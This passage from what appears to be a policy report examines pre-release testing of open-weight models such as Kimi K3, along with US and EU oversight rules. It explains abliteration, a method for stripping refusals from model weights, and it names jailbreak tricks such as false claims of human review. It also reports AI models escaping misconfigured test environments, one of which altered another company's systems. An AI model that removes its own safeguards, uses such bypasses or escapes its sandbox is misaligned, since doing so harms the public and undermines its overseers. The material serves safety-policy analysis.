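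Some of these problems are manageable. Evaluators can use more tasks and test several checkpoints before drawing conclusions. They can work on the developer's servers under a confidentiality agreement, as METR did when it reviewed OpenAI's gpt-oss study, and publish their findings after the launch. The best way to limit false reassurance is to respond to a worrying early score with more tests or a change in the training, and to give the final candidate a full evaluation even if its early scores were low. Early testing is therefore an extra expense, and it would rarely be worth it for a small model that is unlikely to match existing open ones. For a model on the scale of K3.1 Pro, however, a few weeks of an evaluator's time cost very little compared with repeating a stage of training.

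## Releasing through an API first, then publishing the weights

When a developer releases a model through an API before publishing its weights, evaluators who had no access during training can query it while the developer can still delay, change or withhold the weights. This is a form of staged release, in which a developer widens access to a model in steps. Staged release goes back to GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI published in 2019 in four increasingly large versions over nine months because the company worried about misuse.

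Developers also have commercial reasons to launch on an API first, such as earning money from a model before rivals can host it. A preview window can therefore exist even if nobody planned it for safety testing. That seems to have been the case with Kimi K3, although two governments used its preview window to test the model.

### Kimi K3 from launch to upload

Moonshot AI launched K3 in its apps and on its API on 16 July 2026. Its launch post, *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, promised the full weights by 27 July and attached no conditions to that date. The company said it was working with hosting companies and open-source programmers on technical details to make the rollout reliable.

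Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that by 20 July Moonshot had stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity. The shortage also limited testing. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi described access as spotty and was less certain than usual about the model's abilities because few people had been able to try it. Limited capacity gave Moonshot a reason to publish the weights on time, since other companies could then serve the customers it could not.

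The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published their joint findings in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the launch. This was unusually early for an open model. GLM-5.2 came out in June, but CAISI did not publish its assessment until 17 July. Its evaluation of the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking came late enough to include the number of downloads in the model's first month.

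Moonshot then had a Friday and a weekend left before its deadline. It uploaded the weights on Monday, 27 July. It also published a technical report and some of the software it uses to run the model, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

### What the two institutes found

The institutes gave K3 two kinds of hacking test. The first was Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, which contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model starts with a known vulnerability and tries to turn it into a working attack. According to TechInformed, the benchmark grades 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to making the target run whatever the attacker wants (arbitrary code execution).

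The second was the 32-step simulated company network that AISI had also used for GLM-5.2. An attacker has to scout and break into a website, steal passwords, move between machines, tamper with the company's software supply chain and finally copy out data. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. The ExploitBench scores below come from the institutes' chart, as reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

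| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Full network attack completed | 1 of 10 | not given | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Reaching step 17 probably takes less than half the total work, because the later steps take longer and require more specialist knowledge. The single completed attack is harder to interpret because, with only ten attempts, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

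The institutes also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the network. They tested the American models with system-level safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. The table therefore compares the models' capabilities, not how much help a customer could get from each. An attacker with a normal account might have got more help from K3 than from a stronger American model that refused.

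UK AISI and CAISI said their results were preliminary and came from a few benchmarks, and that their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability relied on ExploitBench alone. They also said the simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for actions that would set off alarms, and a route deliberately built in for the attacker.

The institutes also ran only selected tests, citing the specifics of K3's hosting setup. They did not elaborate, but a footnote in AISI's earlier comparison suggests a possible reason. For that study, AISI ran open models on servers other than the developers' own, which it presumably could not do with K3 until Moonshot published the weights.

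K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly at hacking, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the difference. The White House had accused Moonshot of distillation, meaning that it trained K3 on answers from Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so such answers would have taught K3 little about attacks. Some experts doubt the accusation. If it is true, K3's poor hacking results may reflect a lack of training more than a lack of underlying ability, and someone with the weights could supply some of that training. Testers who could only query K3 could not find out how much this would improve its hacking.

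### Effects on the release, and later tests

The findings had no visible effect on the release. Moonshot released the weights by the deadline it had set a week before the institutes published their assessment. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card that accompanies the weights and describes the model, lists more than forty capability benchmarks but gives no safety results and does not mention the assessment. It cites some outside scores as of 23 July, so Moonshot was still working on the card when the assessment came out or afterwards.

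The institutes' main finding was that K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, which Moonshot could reasonably take as support for publishing. They recommended neither release nor delay, so Moonshot didn't necessarily ignore a warning. Their comparison with GLM-5.2 was less reassuring, because it meant K3 would be better at hacking than any model people could already download. Delaying the release to add refusals would have achieved little, since anyone who downloads the model can remove them.

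The week of outside use helped correct first impressions of K3. Semafor's opinion piece *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* called the early technical verdict "kind of 'meh'", noting that K3 was far behind the best models at finding vulnerabilities and used a lot of tokens. Moonshot later removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training, but there is no public evidence that the July assessment led it to do so.

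Later tests have added little to the public record. AISI had planned to run a full comparison on the published weights, but as of 25 November its blog listed no separate post about it. The joint assessment, last updated on 12 August, still describes its results as preliminary.

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), a small independent audit, tested K3 through Moonshot's API, which had a filter, and tested the published weights on another company's servers without one. The model reasoned before answering only on Moonshot's API, so the audit can't separate the filter's effect from that of reasoning. It does show that people testing through the API were testing a filter as well as a model.

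The Next Web (2026) reported on 7 August that K3 had reached the open internet from a misconfigured test environment that the security firm Frontier Security had built on AISI's software. According to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*, another security company, Mindgard, emailed Moonshot on 27 July about a way around the safeguards in Kimi models and says it got a reply only after the BBC asked Moonshot for comment.

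### What fits into eleven days

K3's preview window lasted eleven days, including seven business days before the Monday upload. Testing that began at launch and followed the European code's guideline of 20 business days for most evaluations would have run until 12 August.

| Test | What the evaluator needs | Possible in eleven days? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmarks | Queries and tasks prepared in advance | Yes |
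| Expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe the model by hand | Queries and specialists who are free that week | A short round |
| Removing refusals and testing again | The weights, or a version the developer has altered | Only with that access |
| Retraining for misuse | The weights or a hosted fine-tuning service, and specialist data | A limited attempt, with that access |
| Human uplift trial | Queries and often hundreds of participants | No |

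There is good evidence that automated benchmarks can be run between the API release and the publication of the weights. The institutes published their results within a week, and Moonshot's model card cites K3 scores on seven benchmarks from outside leaderboards as of the same day. But *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that these tests are poor at capturing how a real misuser would work with a model, by trying something, reading the answer and trying again.

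Refusal tests need more access, even when they are quick. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, calls for developers to test open models' resistance to "abliteration" before release. To abliterate a model, someone runs it on harmful and harmless requests and records its internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers. The difference between the average lists for the two kinds of request gives a direction r, scaled to length 1, that is closely linked to refusing. The person then changes each relevant weight matrix W, a table of the model's weights, to:

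W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

The altered matrix can no longer push the model's activity in that direction, and the model mostly stops refusing. Making this change takes far less computing than training a model, so an evaluator with suitable hardware could do it in the first few days. But it requires access to the model's internal activity and weights, which an ordinary API doesn't provide.

Retraining a model as thoroughly as OpenAI retrained gpt-oss takes longer, because the evaluator has to collect specialist material, train on it and try again if the first attempt falls short. An evaluator could prepare much of the data before the launch. If they had the weights from the first day, eleven days might be enough to establish a rough lower bound on what someone misusing the model could achieve.

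A human uplift trial compares people who use the model with a control group who don't. If 10% of the control group complete a task, researchers need about 200 people in each group to detect a rise to 20% among people using the model, with the usual 80% power and 5% significance level. They must also get ethical approval, recruit participants, supervise the work and grade it, which usually takes months.

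A developer can start the trial before the API launch, using a nearly finished version of the model, and then repeat the automated tests on the final version to check that little has changed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cites a human uplift trial and an outside evaluation in its assessment of biological weapons risk. Neither found that the Beam model increased the scale, sophistication or accessibility of harmful activity beyond what a comparable open model allows.

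### Other ways to stage a release

The French company Mistral previewed Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and published the weights in late October, after training the model further. Outsiders had more time to test it than they had with K3, but the version they tested was not the one Mistral released. If the extra training was light, their results may still be a fair guide to the released model, but post-training can change dangerous skills a great deal, as it did between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

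The main benefit of a preview is that the developer can still change the model. But as the Mistral case suggests, if the model changes, the earlier tests will not have been run on the exact version people download. The simplest solution is to freeze the final weights a few days before publication and repeat the automated tests on them. Outsiders would also need some proof that the published weights match the frozen ones.

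Before publishing GLM-5.3 in August, Z.ai reviewed the model's security and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems. This gave the organisations a chance to fix those weaknesses, whereas K3's preview produced a public comparison with other models. Ding and Anderson do not say how many organisations Z.ai warned or how long they had to respond, so it is hard to judge how much the warnings helped.

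Warnings like these also can't cover vulnerabilities the model finds later. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox, for example, started from security fixes, and new fixes keep appearing. A developer that warns organisations before release therefore needs to tell them which vulnerabilities the model has found and what kind of work it can do.

Thinking Machines has proposed the most detailed plan for widening access. After API access for a limited group, a release would open to the public under monitoring and might eventually reach open weights. Different people would get different access along the way:

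- Defenders would query the model early so that they could find and repair weaknesses.
- Vetted defenders could also fine-tune it to build protective tools.
- Vetted safety researchers could examine its internals.
- The public would use a monitored version, which would show how people try to misuse it.

The first step has a precedent among closed models. Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could prepare their defences before wider release.

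The plan also includes a stage of hosted fine-tuning between ordinary API access and open weights. Thinking Machines already sells such a service, Tinker. Customers supply their own data and training methods, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Customers can do more harm than with an ordinary API because they can change the model, but the company can still monitor them and cut off their access. An evaluator could also use such a service to test the effect of retraining before the weights are published. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in recommending a product it sells, though that doesn't weaken the technical argument.

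Thinking Machines gave four outside testers early access to Inkling. FAR.AI tested it for dangerous skills in hacking and in biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Scale AI and Handshake AI covered general misuse and the treatment of vulnerable users. Thinking Machines also fine-tuned versions of the models to comply with harmful requests and found that they remained comparable to existing open models. These tests cover much of what K3's preview missed, but Inkling was an easier case because it was not among the most capable models.

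Thinking Machines would widen access to a model only when the evidence supports it, so publishing the weights is not an automatic last stage. It expects that a model held back today could become safer to release as defences improve. But the company admits it hasn't yet decided what evidence should move a model to the next stage or stop it. Without those rules, a developer under commercial pressure can find a reason to continue after almost any result.

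### What would make a preview window binding

A minimum length would help most if developers announced it before testing began. It has to be long enough to run the tests, decide what the results mean, and act on them. The institutes used seven of K3's eleven days to test the model and publish their findings. If they had found a problem that took two weeks to fix and three days to retest, Moonshot would have needed at least 24 days.

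Clark describes a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for AI companies to share models with a standards body up to 30 days before release. Because 30 days is the maximum, a company could still share a model only a few days before release. A 30-day minimum for the most capable open models would be reasonable under the assumptions of the release calculation. That calculation justified an 18-day delay for a model whose equal would arrive two months later, or 36 days if an API provided half the benefits of the weights in the meantime.

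To make use of the extra time, developers could agree beforehand on a test result that would delay the release of the weights. Suppose Moonshot had promised to hold back K3's weights if the model completed the simulated network attack in at least three of ten attempts. A model that succeeds half the time would be stopped in about 95% of such tests, and one that succeeds a tenth of the time would be wrongly stopped in about 7%. K3 completed the attack once, so it would have passed under this rule but been delayed under a stricter one that allowed no successes.

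The choice between those rules depends on whether a new model is compared with closed models or open ones. A trigger based on the best closed models would have let K3 through easily. One based on any clear advance over downloadable models might have stopped it, since K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2 on average. The agreement would also have to specify what ends the delay, such as a successful retest after retraining or the repair of particular systems. Otherwise one bad result could keep a useful model private indefinitely, and developers would have good reason not to sign up.

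Early access to the weights would let evaluators apply the trigger to the model that misusers will have, without the filter on the developer's API. Moonshot might not want to send its files to two foreign governments, but it could let an evaluator work on Moonshot's servers, or choose an independent organisation that both sides trust. Hosting companies need time to prepare for such a large model anyway, and a developer that sends them the weights early could give evaluators access at the same time.

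## Voluntary testing agreements and the exemption of open models in the United States

The British and American institutes had to fit their tests of Kimi K3 into a schedule that Moonshot had already announced. CAISI gets earlier access to some American models because their developers have agreed to provide it, but those developers keep their best models closed. In August 2026 the White House added a separate voluntary programme for the most powerful models, which excluded open-weight models.

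### How a CAISI agreement works

CAISI announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Meta and Nvidia, which both publish weights, were not among these five companies.

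CAISI is part of the standards agency NIST, whose *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the agreements. Developers let CAISI test models before public release and often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that refusals don't hide what the models can do. CAISI can test in classified facilities and continue testing after release, and experts from other agencies may take part. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

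Evaluators can learn much more from a version without safeguards than from the public API. A full worst-case evaluation would also require retraining the model for misuse, and NIST does not mention retraining.

The tests have led to repairs. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic's work with CAISI showed that users could get past a model's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed the request or by substituting characters in the text, and that Anthropic fixed these weaknesses. Such repairs would do less for an open-weight model, because users can remove its refusals, so findings about what the model can do are more useful than findings about its safeguards.

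CAISI cannot stop a release, so a developer that disagrees with its findings can launch the model anyway. Congress has never given CAISI permanent legal standing. The agency is also subject to political pressure. SecureWorld reports that one director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days because White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic, where he had worked.

The public learns little from the agreements. In June 2026, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI still published assessments of GLM-5.2 and K3 in July, so the pause either was short or did not apply to Chinese open models.

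### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that Trump had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. Work on the order had become more urgent in April, when Anthropic warned that its closed model Mythos was very good at finding software vulnerabilities.

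The order, which appears in full in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave senior security officials 60 days to create a classified test of hacking ability and a threshold for it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross the threshold and so become "covered frontier models". In the same 60 days, officials had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could:

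- ask whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- help choose "trusted partners", which get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public release could be even later. Thirty days alone would be almost three times as long as K3's preview window.

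The order defines a covered model by its hacking ability alone. The definition doesn't mention biological weapons or distinguish between open and closed models. The exemption for open models therefore came later, with the framework, and the administration could remove it without a new order.

Trump also specified that this part of the order does not authorise any requirement for a licence or government approval to develop, publish or distribute a model. Ten days later, however, the Commerce Department used export controls in the letter that led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so developers had reason to doubt how voluntary the new reviews would be. Ramkumar (2026) writes in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that industry executives considered it risky to bypass the reviews, particularly if someone raised safety concerns afterwards. OpenAI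 delayed its latest tools while officials finished the framework.

### What is known about the unpublished framework

Officials presented the finished framework to staff from the main AI companies on 4 August but have not published it. Companies had commented on a draft, but at the meeting they could not scan or photograph the final text, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. Outsiders know about the framework from unnamed people, many of whom are relying on memory.

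Press accounts describe an exemption for open models but differ on whose models it covers. Ramkumar describes an exemption for open models made by American companies. *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, reports that officials told American companies that Chinese open-weight models would not face government testing. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cite three people who described an exemption for open models in general.

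The accounts are consistent if the framework defines covered models as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August. Several people told Axios that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. An open model from any country would fall outside that definition. Similarly, Ramkumar writes that only makers of closed American models would be asked to submit them. The exemption therefore most likely covers both American and Chinese open models, though only the framework's text could settle this.

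The framework also contains a clause on later restrictions. Axios reports that nothing in the framework should be interpreted as restricting open models once they have been released. Officials therefore couldn't cite the framework as grounds for such a restriction, but they would keep whatever other powers they have. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) lists some that the administration has considered:

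- an executive order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches
- the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would cut off American access without a licence
- restrictions based on supply-chain security
- an official advisory against using Chinese models

As reported, the clause also applies only to models that are already public, so it would not prevent the government from asking to test an open model before release. Mitchell (2026) writes in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

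Other parts of the framework would suit open models poorly. During the review, a company would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it. These measures protect weights that are meant to stay secret, but an open developer needs them only until it publishes the weights. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, when changing the training data would be expensive.

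The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed a one-page accord that relies on companies to police themselves and has no formal enforcement mechanism. A summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), lists four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

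Two of the signatories, Meta and Nvidia, publish weights, so the accord covers some open developers that the CAISI agreements do not. But the auditor's job is to check whether a company's controls work, not to test each model before release, and monitoring can't cover downloaded copies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The administration had still not announced any extension of the August framework to open models.

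### The case for the exemption

Eleven days before the August meeting, 25 companies and organisations published a joint letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). The signatories included Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral and the security company CrowdStrike. They argued that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without paying the highest prices for every task. They said customers can also avoid depending on one supplier and keep their data on their own systems.

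The signatories accept that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models about as capable as those attackers use, and that many independent researchers will find flaws that a single company misses. They also consider it dangerous to depend on a few closed models, each of which could fail or be breached. The July break-in at Hugging Face supports their argument. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the company turned to an open model only after the safeguards of leading closed models had blocked its requests for help.

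These are better arguments against banning open models than against testing them. A review of up to 30 days would only delay defenders' access to a model, and trusted partners could have it earlier. The letter itself calls for red-teaming and public investment in evaluation tools. But its signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", and for open weights, evidence of harm may come too late.

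Supporters also worry about losing ground to China. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules penalising open systems would favour closed ones at home and let other countries lead in open models. The newsletter Tech Brew interpreted the exemption as a possible sign that the administration wanted more American open models. The concern about China has some support in Hugging Face figures cited by the Manhattan Institute, which show that Chinese open models received 41% of downloads in the year to February 2026 and American ones 36.5%. A slow review required only of American companies could widen that gap.

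Chinese companies would probably not take part. The framework depends on developers wanting to stay on good terms with the American government, and one person familiar with the discussions told Axios that "China doesn't care about that." Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". China's likely absence is a good reason not to build a voluntary programme around Moonshot, but it doesn't explain why the administration left out Meta and Nvidia, which could have taken part.

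National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference in Las Vegas that open-source AI had a "tremendous role" and that the administration wanted to support American versions. He also argued that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. AI does change quickly enough to make a list of specific tests outdated, but the June order avoids this problem by directing officials to maintain the test and set the threshold, and they could do the same for open models.

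Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models do not yet match the most advanced American ones. If every open model is below the threshold, the exemption has no effect, because none would be covered anyway. It matters only once an open model crosses the threshold, which is also when a mistake would be most serious.

How soon that happens depends on what "state-of-the-art" means, and people who attended the meeting told Axios that the framework does not clearly define the term. If the threshold rises with the best closed models, an open model that is always a few months behind might never reach it, however dangerous it becomes. If the threshold is fixed, the exemption could matter soon, because K3.1 Pro already comes close to Mythos 5 on one key benchmark.

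### The case against it

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, agrees with the letter that a ban would be a terrible idea. But he argues that a developer should have to reduce a model's foreseeable risks whether or not it publishes the weights, because publishing them is a separate business decision.

MacCarthy's main example is Meta's Muse Spark. During security testing, the closed version 1.1 reached the internet because an outside tester had misconfigured the test, and it then altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this in August and was planning to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in testing 1.2 less thoroughly than 1.1 just because anyone will be able to download it. The case for testing 1.2 is stronger still because Meta could not fix a similar problem in copies that people had already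 downloaded. The example is less clear as a criticism of this framework, because Ramkumar reports that Meta might not have had to submit even its closed models.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models. Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit if open competitors had to slow down, but its own models would face the same reviews. NTIA, a federal agency, had recommended in its 2024 review of open weights that the government set criteria for which powerful models should be tested before their weights become widely available.

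A common objection is that testing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards, sometimes in minutes. The better reply is that CAISI could test open models with their safeguards removed, as it already does with closed ones. MacCarthy replies instead that people can also get around a closed model's safeguards, by fine-tuning it or by training another model on its answers. This is not very convincing, because the developer of a closed model can watch its fine-tuning customers and cut them off.

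Deciding what to do when a model fails is harder. MacCarthy wants to ban such models from the American market, which would require Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft to stop offering them. He accepts that some people would still get copies, but argues that laws against guns and copyright infringement are useful even though some people break them. Like duties on hosts, a ban would work better against the largest models than against small ones. It would do little about users abroad, so MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China to address them.

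If an American developer's model were reviewed before upload, while the company still held the only copy of the weights, there would be no need to ban existing copies. A Chinese developer could publish without taking part in a review. MacCarthy thinks access to the American market would give some Chinese companies a reason to cooperate, and that exempting open models gives up this leverage. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that the exemption could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost".

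Critics from both parties also object to the secrecy. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepts that there may be reasons to classify the tests, but told Mitchell there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". The Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan called the decision disappointing. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom of information request for the text. Defenders of the secrecy cite national security and note that the document is still changing.

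Cato Institute (2026) complains that outsiders can't learn which companies are covered, what the criteria are or who the trusted partners will be. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports critics' fear that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. The secrecy matters to open developers in particular, even while they are exempt. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, writes that the White House largely left them out of the preview. A small company that wanted to apply the government's standard to its own model would not know what it was. If officials extend the framework, the companies that joined the August meeting will understand it first.

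### Proposals that combine openness with testing

Several American proposals would encourage open models and could also make them safer. They differ in how much evaluators would see before the weights are public.

| Proposal | What evaluators would see before publication | Consequence of a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Institute's antitrust safe harbour | The release schedule and each model due for release | The developer may not publish until the model passes |
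| Hedlin's advance purchase commitment | Whatever the government makes a condition of payment | The developer loses the payment |
| MacCarthy's mandatory review | Any covered model whose developer wants access to the American market | The model is banned from that market |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Probably only what companies tell the Commerce Department | Probably none |

Leading AI companies want to cooperate against threats such as the theft of their models, but coordination between competitors can break antitrust law, so the companies have asked Congress for a safe harbour, a legal protection against antitrust claims. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting it only to companies that publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after the models pass independent risk evaluations.

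A known schedule would greatly help evaluators. They could recruit people for a human uplift trial months ahead and prepare the data for retraining, neither of which was realistic in the eleven days available for K3. The schedule could also put pressure on them, since a company that has promised a model by a certain date will want it to pass quickly. The institute wants these models to be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish and no threat to their developers' intellectual property, and it admits that few models are suitable. A model that beats the Chinese ones would also be more capable than what people can already download, so it would need especially thorough tests.

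The proposal would affect only companies that want the safe harbour. An open developer that does not want antitrust protection could carry on as before, as could every developer in China.

Hedlin instead proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set criteria for performance and safety. The government would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the companies. He also wants agencies to favour secure American open models in their purchasing.

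If the government paid on delivery, a developer could publish the weights before evaluators had seen them and then apply for the money. The government could prevent this by paying only for models that evaluators had tested, with full access to the weights, before publication. With so much money available, most American open developers would probably accept this condition.

Hedlin's third idea is for closed companies to sell distillation rights, which would let open developers legally train on the closed models' answers. The seller would know about the new model while its developer was still preparing the training data. The seller could withhold answers about hacking or biological weapons, or require a test before release, although a seller that competes with the buyer would be a poor judge of the results.

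He expects wider benefits too. American researchers could develop better methods for removing dangerous capabilities and share those methods with China, as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. An agreement on open models would also be easier to reach if both countries had leading ones, since each would have something to give up.

There is evidence that open models differ in safety. The Manhattan Institute cites CAISI's 2025 tests, in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common tricks to get past its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, at least as well as every DeepSeek model. Resistance to hijacking protects honest users, who have no reason to remove it.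 But a payment scheme that rewarded high refusal rates could spend a lot of money on protection that malicious users can remove after downloading the model.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act passed a House subcommittee on 1 September, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026). The bill would have the Commerce Department support the use of American open models by identifying barriers and coordinating with companies. Evans's office also mentions encouraging "commonsense guardrails" to protect consumers. Officials might learn of a release in advance through this coordination, but supporting adoption does not give evaluators access to a model.

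Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed an independent agency modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. Companies would have a significant say in safety reviews. The effect on open models would depend largely on which companies had that say. Closed developers might favour tests that slow their open competitors, while open developers might try to keep the exemption.

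## Laws that require notice or reports before release

Unlike the White House's voluntary reviews, the European Union's AI Act and the laws on advanced AI that California, New York and Illinois have passed since 2025 are binding. None of these laws exempts the most powerful open-weight models. They require developers to notify officials or publish documents, and differ mainly in how early developers must do so.

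Each law has to identify the models it covers, ideally before anyone can test them. All four do this mainly by training compute, which developers have to plan before a large training run.

### Thresholds for training compute

The US federal government briefly had such a rule. In October 2023, in the same order that led to NTIA's review of open weights, President Biden told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training, or intended to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the weights and how their models performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Because the rule covered planned training, officials could have learned of a model before its training began. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as Özcan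 and colleagues note, before the department had completed a permanent reporting rule. The three state laws use the same 10^26 threshold.

The EU's threshold is 10^25, ten times lower. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) concede that training compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. The Commission uses it because developers can estimate it fairly easily and because it combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in one number. The usual estimate is:

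C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, each of these weights takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the training program calculates how to adjust that weight.

Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its weights at a time. If Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, an assumed figure, the estimate is:

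6 × (104 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP

That estimate is almost twice the EU threshold and less than a fifth of the American one. K3 would cross the EU threshold if trained on about 16 trillion tokens and the American one at about 160 trillion, so the result is sensitive to the assumed number of tokens only for the EU threshold. Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens, which would leave K3 just below the EU threshold. The estimate should include only the weights in use, because counting all 2.8 trillion would make it 27 times too high and put K3 above both thresholds.

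The estimate for Apertus, a family of models from Swiss public research institutions, needs no assumption. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* that the 70-billion-weight model was originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, and on about 2 trillion in the later round. This gives an estimated 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under three quarters of the EU threshold.

The formula leaves out several things, including part of the computation in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own attempts at a task and then trains on them. Writing a token takes about 2N operations, so a token that the model both writes and trains on takes about 8N. Starting from 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, Moonshot would have to add about 98 trillion such tokens to reach 10^26. That is a lot, but K3.1 Pro had much more post-training than K3, and outsiders can't work out the amount from the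 weights. The formula also omits the computation needed to relate distant parts of a long text, which can be substantial.

The legal definitions count more computing than the formula does. All three state laws include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by treating a second round of training as a new model. The EU's total also includes computing used to generate synthetic training data.

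Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, lets the new model benefit from the computing that went into the stronger one, but the state laws don't add that computing to the new model's total. If the White House is right that Moonshot trained K3 on answers from Claude Fable, K3 would be more capable than its training compute suggests. Better training methods have a similar effect because they let a later model match an earlier one with less computing.

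A fixed threshold therefore tends to miss models that catch up using less compute, as many open-weight models do. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today, though analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If the estimate above is right, K3 would fall outside all three state laws, although it was better at hacking than any model already available to download.

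### The EU AI Act

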